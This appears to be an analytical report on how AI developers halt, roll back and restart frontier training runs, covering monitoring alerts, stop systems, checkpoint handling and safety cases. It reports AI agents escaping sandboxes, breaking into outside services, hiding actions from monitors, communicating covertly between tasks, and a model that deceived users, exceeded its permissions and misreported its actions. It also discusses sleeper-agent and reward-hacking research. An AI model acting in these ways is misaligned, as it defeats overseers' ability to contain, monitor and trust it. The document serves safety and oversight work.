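Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly harm follows. OpenAI replayed the records of its July incident through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The agents did not break into Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later, so a pause half an hour after the alert would have prevented the break-in. But because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, the replay is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

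### The incident of September 20, 2026

On September 20, an OpenAI research model got past a network restriction during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The table takes its times from Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) and adds the deadline that the August rule would have set for a highest-priority alert.

| Time since the first successful contact | Event |
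|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| About 42 minutes | Deadline for pausing the run, unless staff have shown the alert to be false |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

*OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically after the alert, but it did not.*

Other accounts differ by a few minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), for instance, puts the alert within 15 minutes and the acknowledgement three minutes later.

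Detection worked, since the alert came well within the 30-minute target. About 90% of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. The automatic stop failed. The operating procedure also failed, because staff were unsure whether they should stop the run themselves. An unreliable automatic stop can be worse than none, because someone who expects serious alerts to end a run automatically may assume an alert is minor if the run is still going.

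If staff had applied the August rule, they would have ended the run about two hours earlier, without needing to know why the automatic stop had failed. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. It also paused training of its most capable models, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), and decided to start a new run instead of resuming this one.

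One prompt alert does not show that detection is generally reliable. OpenAI's review found other cases of agents reaching outside services, and its monitoring had not flagged all of them as seriously as it should have. Mediafax also reported that some alerts had been misread. When an agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, its attempt to get out was taken to have failed, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. It would be better to judge alerts only by whether the model crossed a boundary, since a model that gained nothing the first time may try again.

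In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a more basic weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. In its own later tests, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This wording does not rule out a more difficult route.

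### Automatic pauses and false stops

The proposed automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts would help if the on-call engineer slept through one, but it would not have stopped the run on September 20. A countdown that only a recorded decision could cancel would have stopped it after half an hour.

Depending on the risk, OpenAI's monitoring model can already pause a job directly instead of only raising an alert, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

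Some automatic pauses will stop safe runs. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Monitors for training runs presumably make both kinds of mistake too.

Suppose a safe 90-day run on 100,000 chips produces 40 high-priority alerts, all false. Staff fail to acknowledge two within 10 minutes and cannot settle ten within 30 minutes. Each pause idles the whole cluster for an hour, which costs $274,000 at the rental price used earlier.

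| When the run pauses automatically | False stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acknowledges the alert within 10 minutes | 2 | $0.5 million |
| Nobody records a decision within 30 minutes | 10 | $2.7 million |
| Immediately, at every high-priority alert | 40 | $11 million |

The chips for the whole run would cost about $590 million, so even the second rule adds less than 0.5% to that cost. The second rule costs $2.2 million more than the first, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by at least 1 in 4,600. Pausing immediately costs another $8.2 million, so it would have to lower the chance by at least a further 1 in 1,200 to be worthwhile.

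With 400 false alerts instead of 40, immediate pauses would cost $110 million and leave the cluster idle for almost a fifth of the run. The company would then do better to improve the monitor first, or to reserve immediate pauses for the clearest violations, such as a model reaching the internet from an offline sandbox.

An hour per pause may also be too low an estimate, because restarting can cause further problems. In one outage of OpenAI's customer services, an automatic safeguard had paused some of the software that assigns chips to models, while other systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the safeguard was released, all the changes took effect at once and briefly removed several inference engines (the programs that run the models) from service. OpenAI put the disruption at about 30 minutes. A training team should clear or check any queued work before lifting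 an automatic pause.

### Stopping work on several clusters

In an RL run, some chips generate the model's attempts, others adjust its weights, and ordinary computers run the sandboxes and graders. These parts may be in different clusters, each with its own management software, and stopping one does not necessarily stop the rest.

If each of 20 clusters has a 99% chance of stopping when ordered to, and they fail independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one keeps running. Sending the order again helps if a message was lost, but not if a cluster's management software is down.

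An earlier outage at OpenAI shows how that can happen. Simon Willison, a software developer, highlighted the company's account of it. OpenAI had hundreds of clusters around the world, and a new data-collection service overloaded their management software, which failed on most of the large ones. Programs that are already running can largely carry on without that software, so a model could keep working with no way for a stop order to reach it.

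Control Room, OpenAI's central stop system, avoids part of this problem by making each job keep asking for permission:

1. A researcher registers a job and receives an identifier for it.
2. The job sends this identifier whenever it asks a model for output.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. Once someone has stopped the job, every engine refuses its requests.

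A stop does not depend on any action by the job, and the same identifier works across all the models and engines the job uses. Checking each request afresh would create too much traffic, so the engines rely on recent permissions for a short time, and a stop can therefore take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts those seconds from the decision to intervene, so the figure excludes the time people take to decide. On September 20, Control Room would have saved little time unless staff or the monitor had ordered a stop sooner.

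Since Control Room refuses all requests when it is down, a broken connection should cause an unnecessary stop rather than a missed one. In the 20-cluster example, the same faults would idle some chips but not leave a dangerous job running.

Cutting off a model's output does not end everything the model has started. CIOL points out that the underlying research process may keep running. A program that the model launched earlier could still be sending data from its sandbox, for example. To confirm a stop, staff should therefore check that:

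- no engine is producing output for the job;
- its sandboxes have shut down and have no open network connections;
- nothing is still changing the model's weights;
- no other job is using the same model.

The last check requires a complete list of jobs. OpenAI continually looks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider. A company may also depend on data centres it does not control, as Stan notes. It would then need an agreement with their owners about who can shut down its work and how quickly.

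### What a rehearsal should measure

A company can find many of these faults before a run by staging a harmless violation and following it through all six steps. It should record:

- how long the alert takes, and whether it has the right priority;
- how long staff take to acknowledge it at night, when the first person on call does not answer;
- how long they take to record a decision;
- when the last cluster stops producing output, and when the last process ends;
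- how long a safe restart takes, and how much work is lost.

The slowest result is more useful than the average, since a dangerous job can keep running if one cluster fails to stop. Some rehearsals should also disable the automatic stop without warning on-call staff. This would recreate the conditions of September 20 and show whether staff now stop a run themselves. Replaying old records, as OpenAI did with the July incident, tests detection and alerts but none of the later steps.

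A few successful rehearsals prove little about reliability. If a stop system works 20 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. A company can automate most of these tests on small jobs. At $2.74 per chip-hour, 300 one-hour tests on eight chips each would cost about $6,600. The company would still need some full rehearsals, because some problems arise only across many clusters. A full rehearsal that idled the whole 100,000-chip cluster for an hour would add less than 0.05% to the chip cost of the 90-day run.

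*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised an early version of the framework for including "safety drills" to test how OpenAI would cope in an emergency. After another service outage, OpenAI also said it was planning regular disaster recovery drills, though these are for restoring a service, not stopping one. CIOL found no independent test results for Control Room under different operating conditions.

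Governments may soon require such tests. On September 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order directing state officials to promote a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and test it regularly, according to Stan. Two days later, OpenAI's monitor issued an alert within minutes, but its staff took two and a half hours to end the run. An inspector who tested only the shutdown mechanism would miss most of that delay, so the test should begin with an alert and include the people who must act on it.

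## Keeping, rolling back or discarding checkpoints

Once every process in the run has ended, only its checkpoints remain. The company has to decide whether to resume training from one of them and what to do with the rest.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint holds the model's weights, the optimizer state and the run's position in the training data. The optimizer is the part of the training software that decides how far to adjust each weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent error signals and one of their squares. The run can continue without these averages, but it may be unstable until the software rebuilds them. The saved position lets the run resume without repeating or skipping text.

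The table shows the estimated size of a checkpoint for a model with one trillion parameters (weights). The estimate assumes a common setup in which the chips calculate with a two-byte copy of each weight, while the optimizer adjusts a more precise four-byte copy.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
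| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 8 terabytes |
| Position in the data, step count and random-number settings | – | Negligible |
| Total | 14 | 14 terabytes |

Developers can make the checkpoint smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek stored Adam's averages in two bytes each when it trained its V3 model in 2024, and doing the same here would reduce the total to 10 terabytes. An RL run may also need a record of the tasks in progress and a fixed copy of the original model for comparison.

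Storing one checkpoint costs very little. At an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing all 14 terabytes costs $280 a month, and storing only the two-byte weights costs $40.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose a save stops training for *δ* minutes, the cluster fails every *M* minutes on average, and the software saves every *T* minutes. Saving takes up a share *δ/T* of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a share *T/2M*. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal:

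*T = √(2 × δ × M)*

This is the Young–Daly formula, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006. With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, *T* is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The cluster then loses about 5% of its time to saving and another 5% to repeated work.

Three hours between failures is realistic for a large cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of pretraining Meta's largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. The run stopped 466 times, and failures caused 419 of those stops, or about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78% of the failures to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times.

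The other 47 stops were planned, for work such as updating firmware or changing the data, so Meta chose to stop and resume a frontier run almost once a day.

In 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, reported that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs had spent 97% of its time on productive training. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have published comparable figures for their 2026 runs, which used far more chips.

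Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes. If each save took one minute, the cluster would have to save every eight minutes and would lose about a quarter of its time. Faster storage would avoid most of this loss. Meta's system could sustain two terabytes a second, enough to write the 14-terabyte checkpoint in seven seconds. At that speed, the cluster would save about every two and a half minutes and lose about 9% of its time.

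### How much work a pause destroys

A deliberate pause loses very little work. If checkpoints are saved every 19 minutes, an immediate stop loses at most 19 minutes of training, and nine and a half on average. On 100,000 chips, the average loss is worth about $43,000 at the rental price used earlier, less than 1% of the cost of leaving the cluster idle for a day. If staff can safely wait a minute to save first, they lose almost nothing.

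A stop can lose somewhat more work during RL, because the model may be hours into a task. Suppose 60% of the chips are generating attempts that take two hours each, and the software cannot save an unfinished attempt. A stop then discards an average of one hour's work on 60,000 chips, worth about $164,000. This is still small, and the company can reduce it by letting harmless tasks finish.

A short pause does not waste a training run, because the run's value is in the checkpoint, which the pause leaves intact. In a rollback, the company deliberately gives up work it has saved.

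That choice is available only if the company kept a checkpoint from before the fault began. A 90-day run that saves every 19 minutes produces about 6,800 checkpoints, which would take up 95,000 terabytes and cost $1.9 million a month to store, so developers delete most of them as they go. Staff may not notice a fault for weeks, but keeping one full checkpoint per day would let the company return to within a day of any point in the run, and would cost only about $25,000 a month by the end.

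### The choice after a halt

Suppose a model needs 60 days of pretraining and 30 days of RL on 100,000 chips. On day 20 of RL, staff halt the run because the model has begun trying to escape its sandbox. The behaviour seems to have started three days earlier. The table compares the company's options, counting only the chip time it would have to repeat.

| Choice | Cost | Risk of theft | Chance that the fault remains | Temptation to resume the old run |
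|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume from the latest checkpoint | None | High, since many machines hold the weights | High, unless the fault was outside the model | Already resumed |
| Roll back three days | $20 million | High for the active copy | Moderate, since the fault may be older than it looks | Moderate, with a newer checkpoint three days ahead |
| Retrain from the pretrained base | $132 million | High for the active copy | Low, if the fault arose in RL and the company has fixed its cause | Strong, with 20 days of finished work in storage |
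| Keep only for study | $132 million for a replacement, plus storage | Lower if offline | Certain, but confined to the stored copy | Strong unless the training team loses access |
| Delete | $132 million for a replacement | None, if every copy is gone | None in these weights, though other models may have inherited it | None |

The last two options concern the faulty checkpoints, so a company can combine either one with a rollback or retraining. If the company also deleted the pretrained base, replacing it would cost another $395 million.

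Resuming makes the most sense when the fault lies in the systems around the model. Help Net Security reported, for example, that OpenAI used its August pause to harden its research environments and have them attacked as a test. But repairing a sandbox does not change the model's weights.

Further training may not remove a fault from a checkpoint. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. One safety method, which trained the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, instead taught them to recognise the real trigger more accurately.

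Those researchers had planted the fault, but in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found something similar in a model that learned to cheat during RL. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports that ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Other remedies worked much better, including preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training. A developer that resumes from a faulty checkpoint should therefore test the model on the kind of task where the fault appeared, rather than rely on its behavior in chat.

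### Finding a clean checkpoint

Developers already use rollbacks for ordinary technical faults. While Google was training its PaLM model in 2022, the prediction error jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, Google went back to a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The jumps did not recur at those points. The error also didn't jump when Google trained on the same data from a different checkpoint, so the data alone did not cause the jumps.

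The start of unsafe behaviour is harder to date than a jump on a graph. If the behaviour persists once it appears, a company can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of the run, and repeat. This would find the starting point among 20 daily checkpoints in about five tests. But a tendency may develop before the model acts on it, and any single test can miss a rare behaviour.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault was already present in the three-day-old checkpoint. It uses the test from an earlier example, which catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. If the checkpoint passes, there is still a 17% chance it has the fault. The company could go back to an earlier checkpoint, or test this one a different way before training from it.

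Rolling back also fails if the resumed run reinforces the same behaviour. When Anthropic undid three days of RL on Mythos Preview, restoring the older weights could not by itself prevent the same reward from producing the same behaviour again. A company also has to find and change the environment or grader that rewarded the behaviour, or it will spend money repeating the training with the same result.

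The $20 million rollback is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by at least 0.2 percentage points. Retraining from the base costs a further $112 million, so it would have to lower the chance by another 1.1 points. A reduction that large is plausible when a model has tried to break out and nobody knows why, but less plausible when staff have found one broken grader and know exactly when the fault began.

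### OpenAI's two decisions in September 2026

OpenAI handled two faulty models differently in the same month. One was a research model that contacted an outside chatbot on September 20. OpenAI planned a new run to replace it, and Stan quotes the company as writing, "We will not resume training this particular model."

This comes closer to an abandonment than any other public case from 2026. But a promise not to resume the run still lets OpenAI keep the weights for study and start a new run from the same pretrained base, in which case it would have given up only the RL. Outsiders also can't tell how much this cost without knowing how far the run had got. Discarding two days of RL would be an easy precaution, but discarding two months would be strong evidence that OpenAI can ignore money already spent.

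The other model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because it deceived users and overstepped its permissions. Astra was not involved in the chatbot incident, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI expected to use Astra's base for more reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian report based on one in The Wall Street Journal.

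If "base" means the pretrained model from before RL, OpenAI was discarding all the training that might have taught GPT-6.1 to overstep. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the plan as "continuing to refine the underlying model", which could also mean training GPT-6.1 itself further. In that case, the fault would be much more likely to remain.

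Even returning to the pretrained base model would not have been enough on its own. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had become more persistent and that the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. If the same rewards taught the model both persistence and unauthorised behaviour, a new run with those rewards would probably produce another model that acted without permission. OpenAI did plan to investigate the causes, which is the right approach if the investigation finishes before the new training begins.

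OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1 and 47 days after frontier training resumed. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's run took 90 to 165 days, so OpenAI probably didn't pretrain a new base for GPT-6.2 in that time. It may have reused GPT-6.1's base or used another that it had already trained, but Bloomberg's account doesn't establish which.

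The two decisions can be consistent. The September 20 model had crossed a real security boundary during training, whereas OpenAI found GPT-6.1's faults in internal tests and could measure them against an earlier version. GPT-6.1's base was also probably worth far more than one research run. But that second reason is the kind a company finds easiest to accept, and GPT-6.2 came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Evidence that GPT-6.2 stays within its permissions better than GPT-6.1 did would be more persuasive than OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-6.1 back.

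### Limiting theft and the temptation to resume

A thief who only wants to run the model can ignore the optimizer state and copy two terabytes of weights. At one gigabit per second, that takes about four and a half hours. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from the storage system to a hundredth of that speed, copying the weights takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice.

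An offline, encrypted copy is safer still, but researchers have to load the weights onto chips to study them. The company could keep a small, separate cluster with no outside connection for this. It would also have to find the copies that staff made for evaluations, backups and outside assessors, because securing the other copies does little good if one is forgotten and left unsecured.

Deleting the optimizer state while keeping the weights shrinks the checkpoint but doesn't prevent a restart. Engineers can start a fresh optimizer from the weights alone and gradually increase the size of its adjustments.

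Taking access away from the training team works better. The company could divide the decryption key between the head of safety and someone outside research, so that neither could release the checkpoint alone. It should also record why it is keeping the checkpoint and when it will review that decision. Otherwise, a model that staff kept for study can become a candidate for release six months later, when the rival is ahead and fewer people remember what was wrong with it.

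### Tracing what the faulty model produced

Deleting a model does not remove what other models learned from it. Developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, and use models to write training tasks or grade other models' attempts at them. A faulty model could have passed on its behaviour in any of these ways before anyone halted its training.

Checking the output for bad examples may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one copy of a model a preference for owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained another copy on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

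The same thing happened with a misaligned model. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output, yet a model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different bases. The researchers built in these faults deliberately and used much less data than a frontier run does, so the figures are a poor guide to how strongly a fault would spread in practice. The results do suggest first checking models that share a base with the faulty one. If OpenAI builds several GPT-6 models on the base of GPT-6.1, for example, it should be especially careful about training them on GPT-6.1's output.

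A company can trace the effects if it has recorded which checkpoint produced each dataset and which datasets went into each run:

1. Identify the earliest checkpoint that shows the fault, and treat the few before it as suspect.
2. List the data, grades, test results and code that these checkpoints and later ones produced.
3. Find every run that used any of this material, including runs for monitoring models.
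4. Test the resulting models for the original fault, beginning with those that share its base.
5. Remove the material, and roll back or retrain any model that shows the fault.

The grades and test results are easy to overlook. GPT-6.1 sometimes misreported its own actions. If a company has used such a model to check other models' work, it cannot fully trust those checks.

American regulators have required companies to delete models along with the data behind them. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. That case concerned privacy rather than safety, but a developer facing a similar order would need the same records to know which models the order covered.

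### Keeping weights as evidence

Logs show what a model did on one occasion, but with the weights, investigators can put the model back in the same situation many times and measure how often it does the same thing. They can also change one detail, such as whether the task is possible without cheating, and see whether the behaviour stops. These tests also require the exact sandbox, tools and instructions, so the company should save those with the checkpoint.

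An earlier, clean checkpoint is just as useful, because researchers can train from it again with and without a suspected environment to find out whether that environment caused the fault. This is the best reason to keep the whole 14 terabytes, since a fair repeat needs the original optimizer state and position in the data. Repeating three days on the full cluster would cost $20 million, but a smaller version of the experiment might answer the question for much less.

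The law may also require a company to keep the weights. The Korea Times reported in late September that Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, had asked a court for an injunction, and that an OpenAI executive was due to appear before an Australian government committee about unauthorised access to government websites. In the United States, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. A developer that deletes a model days after an incident may have a good security reason, but it will struggle to prove that this was its only reason. Before deleting anything, it should take legal advice and let an outside assessor examine the model.

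The argument for keeping a checkpoint as evidence weakens after investigators have reproduced the fault and found its cause. They have less to learn from it, but it would be just as dangerous if stolen. If the model could carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, that risk may justify deleting the checkpoint once the investigation and any legal duty to keep it have ended.

### Preserving a model for its own sake

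Some philosophers and developers think that AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), suggest storing the states of AI systems so that people could later restore or compensate any that turned out to have been wronged. Even people who don't believe that present models are conscious could accept this argument, because deletion is irreversible and storing one set of weights costs about $480 a year in the earlier example. Even a small chance that the model's continued existence matters could therefore justify keeping it.

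In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released, and of any it later used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included safety, because Claude models had taken misaligned actions in some tests when they faced replacement, and the possible welfare of its models. The commitment would not cover a model whose training was halted partway and that was never released or used significantly inside the company.

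There are good objections to extending it to every halted run. A stored file isn't running, so it is unclear how keeping it would benefit the model unless someone intends to run it again. It is also unclear which of 6,800 checkpoints would count as the model. And the main expected cost comes from the risk that someone steals a dangerous system, rather than from storage. Even a 1 in 20 million yearly chance of a theft that caused $10 billion in harm would add $500 a year to the expected cost, which is more than storage costs.

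The case for preservation is therefore strongest for models that would do little damage if stolen. For a dangerous model, a company could keep a single encrypted copy offline and allow nobody to train it further. This would address most of the concern about the model's interests, which requires keeping the weights but not finishing the run.

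## Deciding when to restart

Choosing a checkpoint to resume from does not establish that resuming is safe, and the pressure to resume grows with every idle day. At the rental price used earlier, keeping 100,000 chips idle for another week costs about $46 million. That is worth paying if the extra week lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by at least 0.46 percentage points, or by at least 0.14 points if staff have found equally valuable work for 70% of the chips.

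### How the halts of 2026 ended

The table lists the main halts from July 2026 onwards, with the condition that each company gave for resuming.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Stated condition for resuming | Announced decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research in which models could run code or use internet tools | July break-in at Hugging Face | From July, with a different end for each workload | New security controls on the workload | The company |
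| OpenAI: RL on models meant for deployment | Break-in and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | The company |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Break-in and early evidence about Astra | Until August 28 | Tests on smaller runs and more evidence of alignment | The company |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Break-ins during its evaluations | Evaluations from July 23, RL for several weeks | Manual review of some environments | The company |
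| OpenAI: tool-using training, evaluation and inference of its most capable models | Research model's internet access on September 20 | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | The company |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run | No incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on safeguards | Amodei |

OpenAI's summer halt began on July 20, when it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (A container is a package that isolates a program from others on the same machine.) OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way for models to run code, then decided case by case which other workloads could resume.

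Workloads that ran model-written code needed a stronger sandbox before they could resume. OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that a break-in at one workload or service would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Some workloads met the new requirements quickly, while others needed more engineering. On August 7, OpenAI set a stricter standard for work on Astra and on cybersecurity, and many workloads had still not met it by August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

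The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing a Critical model. The company wrote this condition before the halt, which is an advantage, but OpenAI also decides what counts as sufficient.

On August 18, OpenAI gave a more specific condition for restarting its largest planned RL run. It would first use smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On September 1, it announced that the run had restarted on August 28 and attributed the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment. OpenAI published some alignment results for Astra in the same post, but didn't connect them to the run or say what result it would have required before restarting. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met its August condition or settled for an easier one.

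Anthropic gave even less detail. In mid-August, Axios reported, it claimed that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Its external cyber evaluations had already been stopped for more than three weeks by then, but it did not disclose this, or the pause in higher-risk RL, until August 31. The environments it still held back had to pass manual review, but Anthropic did not explain the criteria.

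OpenAI's September pause ended on October 1, when the company resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models. According to the Associated Press, it had promised to resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, The Tribune reported. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

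Anthropic's hold on its next pretraining run is the only one of these halts with a restart still to come. It may last beyond January if the company makes too little progress on its safeguards, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

### Restarting in stages

A partial restart limits how much work an undiscovered fault can affect. Suppose a company has 50 workloads, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault that the repairs missed. If it restores all of them at once, there is a 39% chance that at least one has such a fault. If it restores five and watches them for a week, the chance that at least one of the five has such a fault is about 5%, and staff have far fewer logs to read.

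Testing a few workloads first works less well when they share a service. A fault in the container service would affect all 50, so testing five would expose the company to nearly the same danger as testing them all. A week without incidents can also be misleading. OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board for about two months before the July break-in, so a short trial might have found nothing wrong.

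The order of the restart matters too. Putting safety and alignment work first, as OpenAI did, makes sense because that research could help decide what else was safe. The reason some small experimental runs had to wait longer than the largest one is less clear. One explanation is that engineers had concentrated on securing the large run, while small experiments used more varied and less thoroughly tested environments. Another is that the large run was worth more. Leaving 1,000 chips idle costs only about $66,000 a day, so a company can delay its small runs much more easily.

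OpenAI's description of its summer pause allows for a restart in stages. In September, OpenAI wrote that it "did not halt all research" and promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. A company that restarts in stages should publish which workloads are still paused, because it could truthfully say that "training has resumed" after restarting only one.

### The safety case as a condition for restarting

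A safety case gives reviewers a specific argument to challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to deployment and to development, including training and fine-tuning. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A company therefore has to decide how much risk it will accept before anyone can judge whether the case succeeds.

OpenAI's September guidelines on frontier RL apply to restarts as well as to runs already under way. The next table lists the technical requirements that The Indian Express reported and findings that would undermine each part of the case.

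| Part of the case | What the guidelines recommend | Findings that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Agents and people check the training tasks; graders penalise attempts to exploit them; training has limits on how often a model recognises that it is in a test | The model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test |
| Containment | Frontier checkpoints attack the sandboxes and every service the model could touch | A later checkpoint is better at hacking than the one that carried out the attacks |
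| Monitoring | Live monitors catch nearly all misaligned actions; automated graders never see the model's reasoning; nobody can edit the transcripts | Staff find an unauthorised action that the monitor missed, or a grader that saw the reasoning |

*The last column is inferred from the recommendations.*

The rule about graders protects the monitoring. If a grader could see the model's written reasoning and penalized suspicious thoughts, training might teach the model to leave those thoughts out while still acting on them, and the monitor would have less to detect. The developer would then have to withdraw any part of the safety case that relied on reading the model's reasoning, even if the model had behaved perfectly since.

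Using frontier checkpoints to attack the sandbox is a more realistic test than using an older model, but it gives a capable model practice at escaping. The guidelines therefore call for a safety analysis beforehand. The developer should also keep the transcripts of these attacks out of later training data.

The guidelines also call for developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, according to IT之家. A safety case for a restarted run would fail if the new run still used grades from the model whose behaviour caused the halt.

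A safety case can combine the three kinds of safeguard in a simple calculation:

*chance of harm = chance the model tries to escape × chance the sandbox fails × chance monitoring fails to stop it*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model will try to escape during the rest of the run. If it does, the sandbox has a 10% chance of failing, and monitoring then has a 20% chance of failing too. The overall risk of an escape is therefore 0.4%. If an escape would cause $10 billion of harm, an $80 million halt is justified only when the risk is above 0.8%, so the run could resume.

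The 20% for monitoring has to be the chance that monitoring fails after the sandbox has failed. A model that can break out of a sandbox is probably better than average at evading a monitor. If monitoring misses half of those escapes, the overall risk rises to 1% and the run should stay halted. The monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood found is a good reason not to treat the safeguards as independent.

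### What such an argument can establish

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished several arguments that a developer could make. It could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop the model if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try. (They also described a fourth argument, for much more powerful systems, that relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.)

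OpenAI can no longer base a safety case on Astra's inability to carry out cyberattacks. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A safety case for training Astra further therefore has to rest mainly on control and trust.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) works through an argument from control. Its first author is Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed. Korbak and colleagues imagined a company that wanted to use an AI agent internally without letting it steal data. A red team deliberately builds a model that tries to steal data in a test environment, and the company measures how often the controls stop it. The company then has to defend three claims:

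1. The red team's model was at least as good at stealing data as the real one could be.
2. The controls work at least as well in actual use as in the test.
3. The company's estimate of the risk in actual use errs on the side of caution.

All three become harder to defend during training, because the model keeps changing. A sandbox that contained the September checkpoint may not contain the November one. OpenAI's guidelines similarly note that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power (OpenAI, September).

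*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. For OpenAI's October restart, that context was training without the live internet. If engineers later added a web tool to the same run, the safety case would no longer cover what the model was doing. A developer should therefore specify when each case expires, such as when the model gets a new tool, makes a large gain on a hacking test or completes a fixed amount of further training.

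Safety cases can become a paperwork exercise in other industries too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the crucial dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A training team whose model has run for months without a known incident could easily make the same assumption.

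### Dates, fixes and evidence about the model

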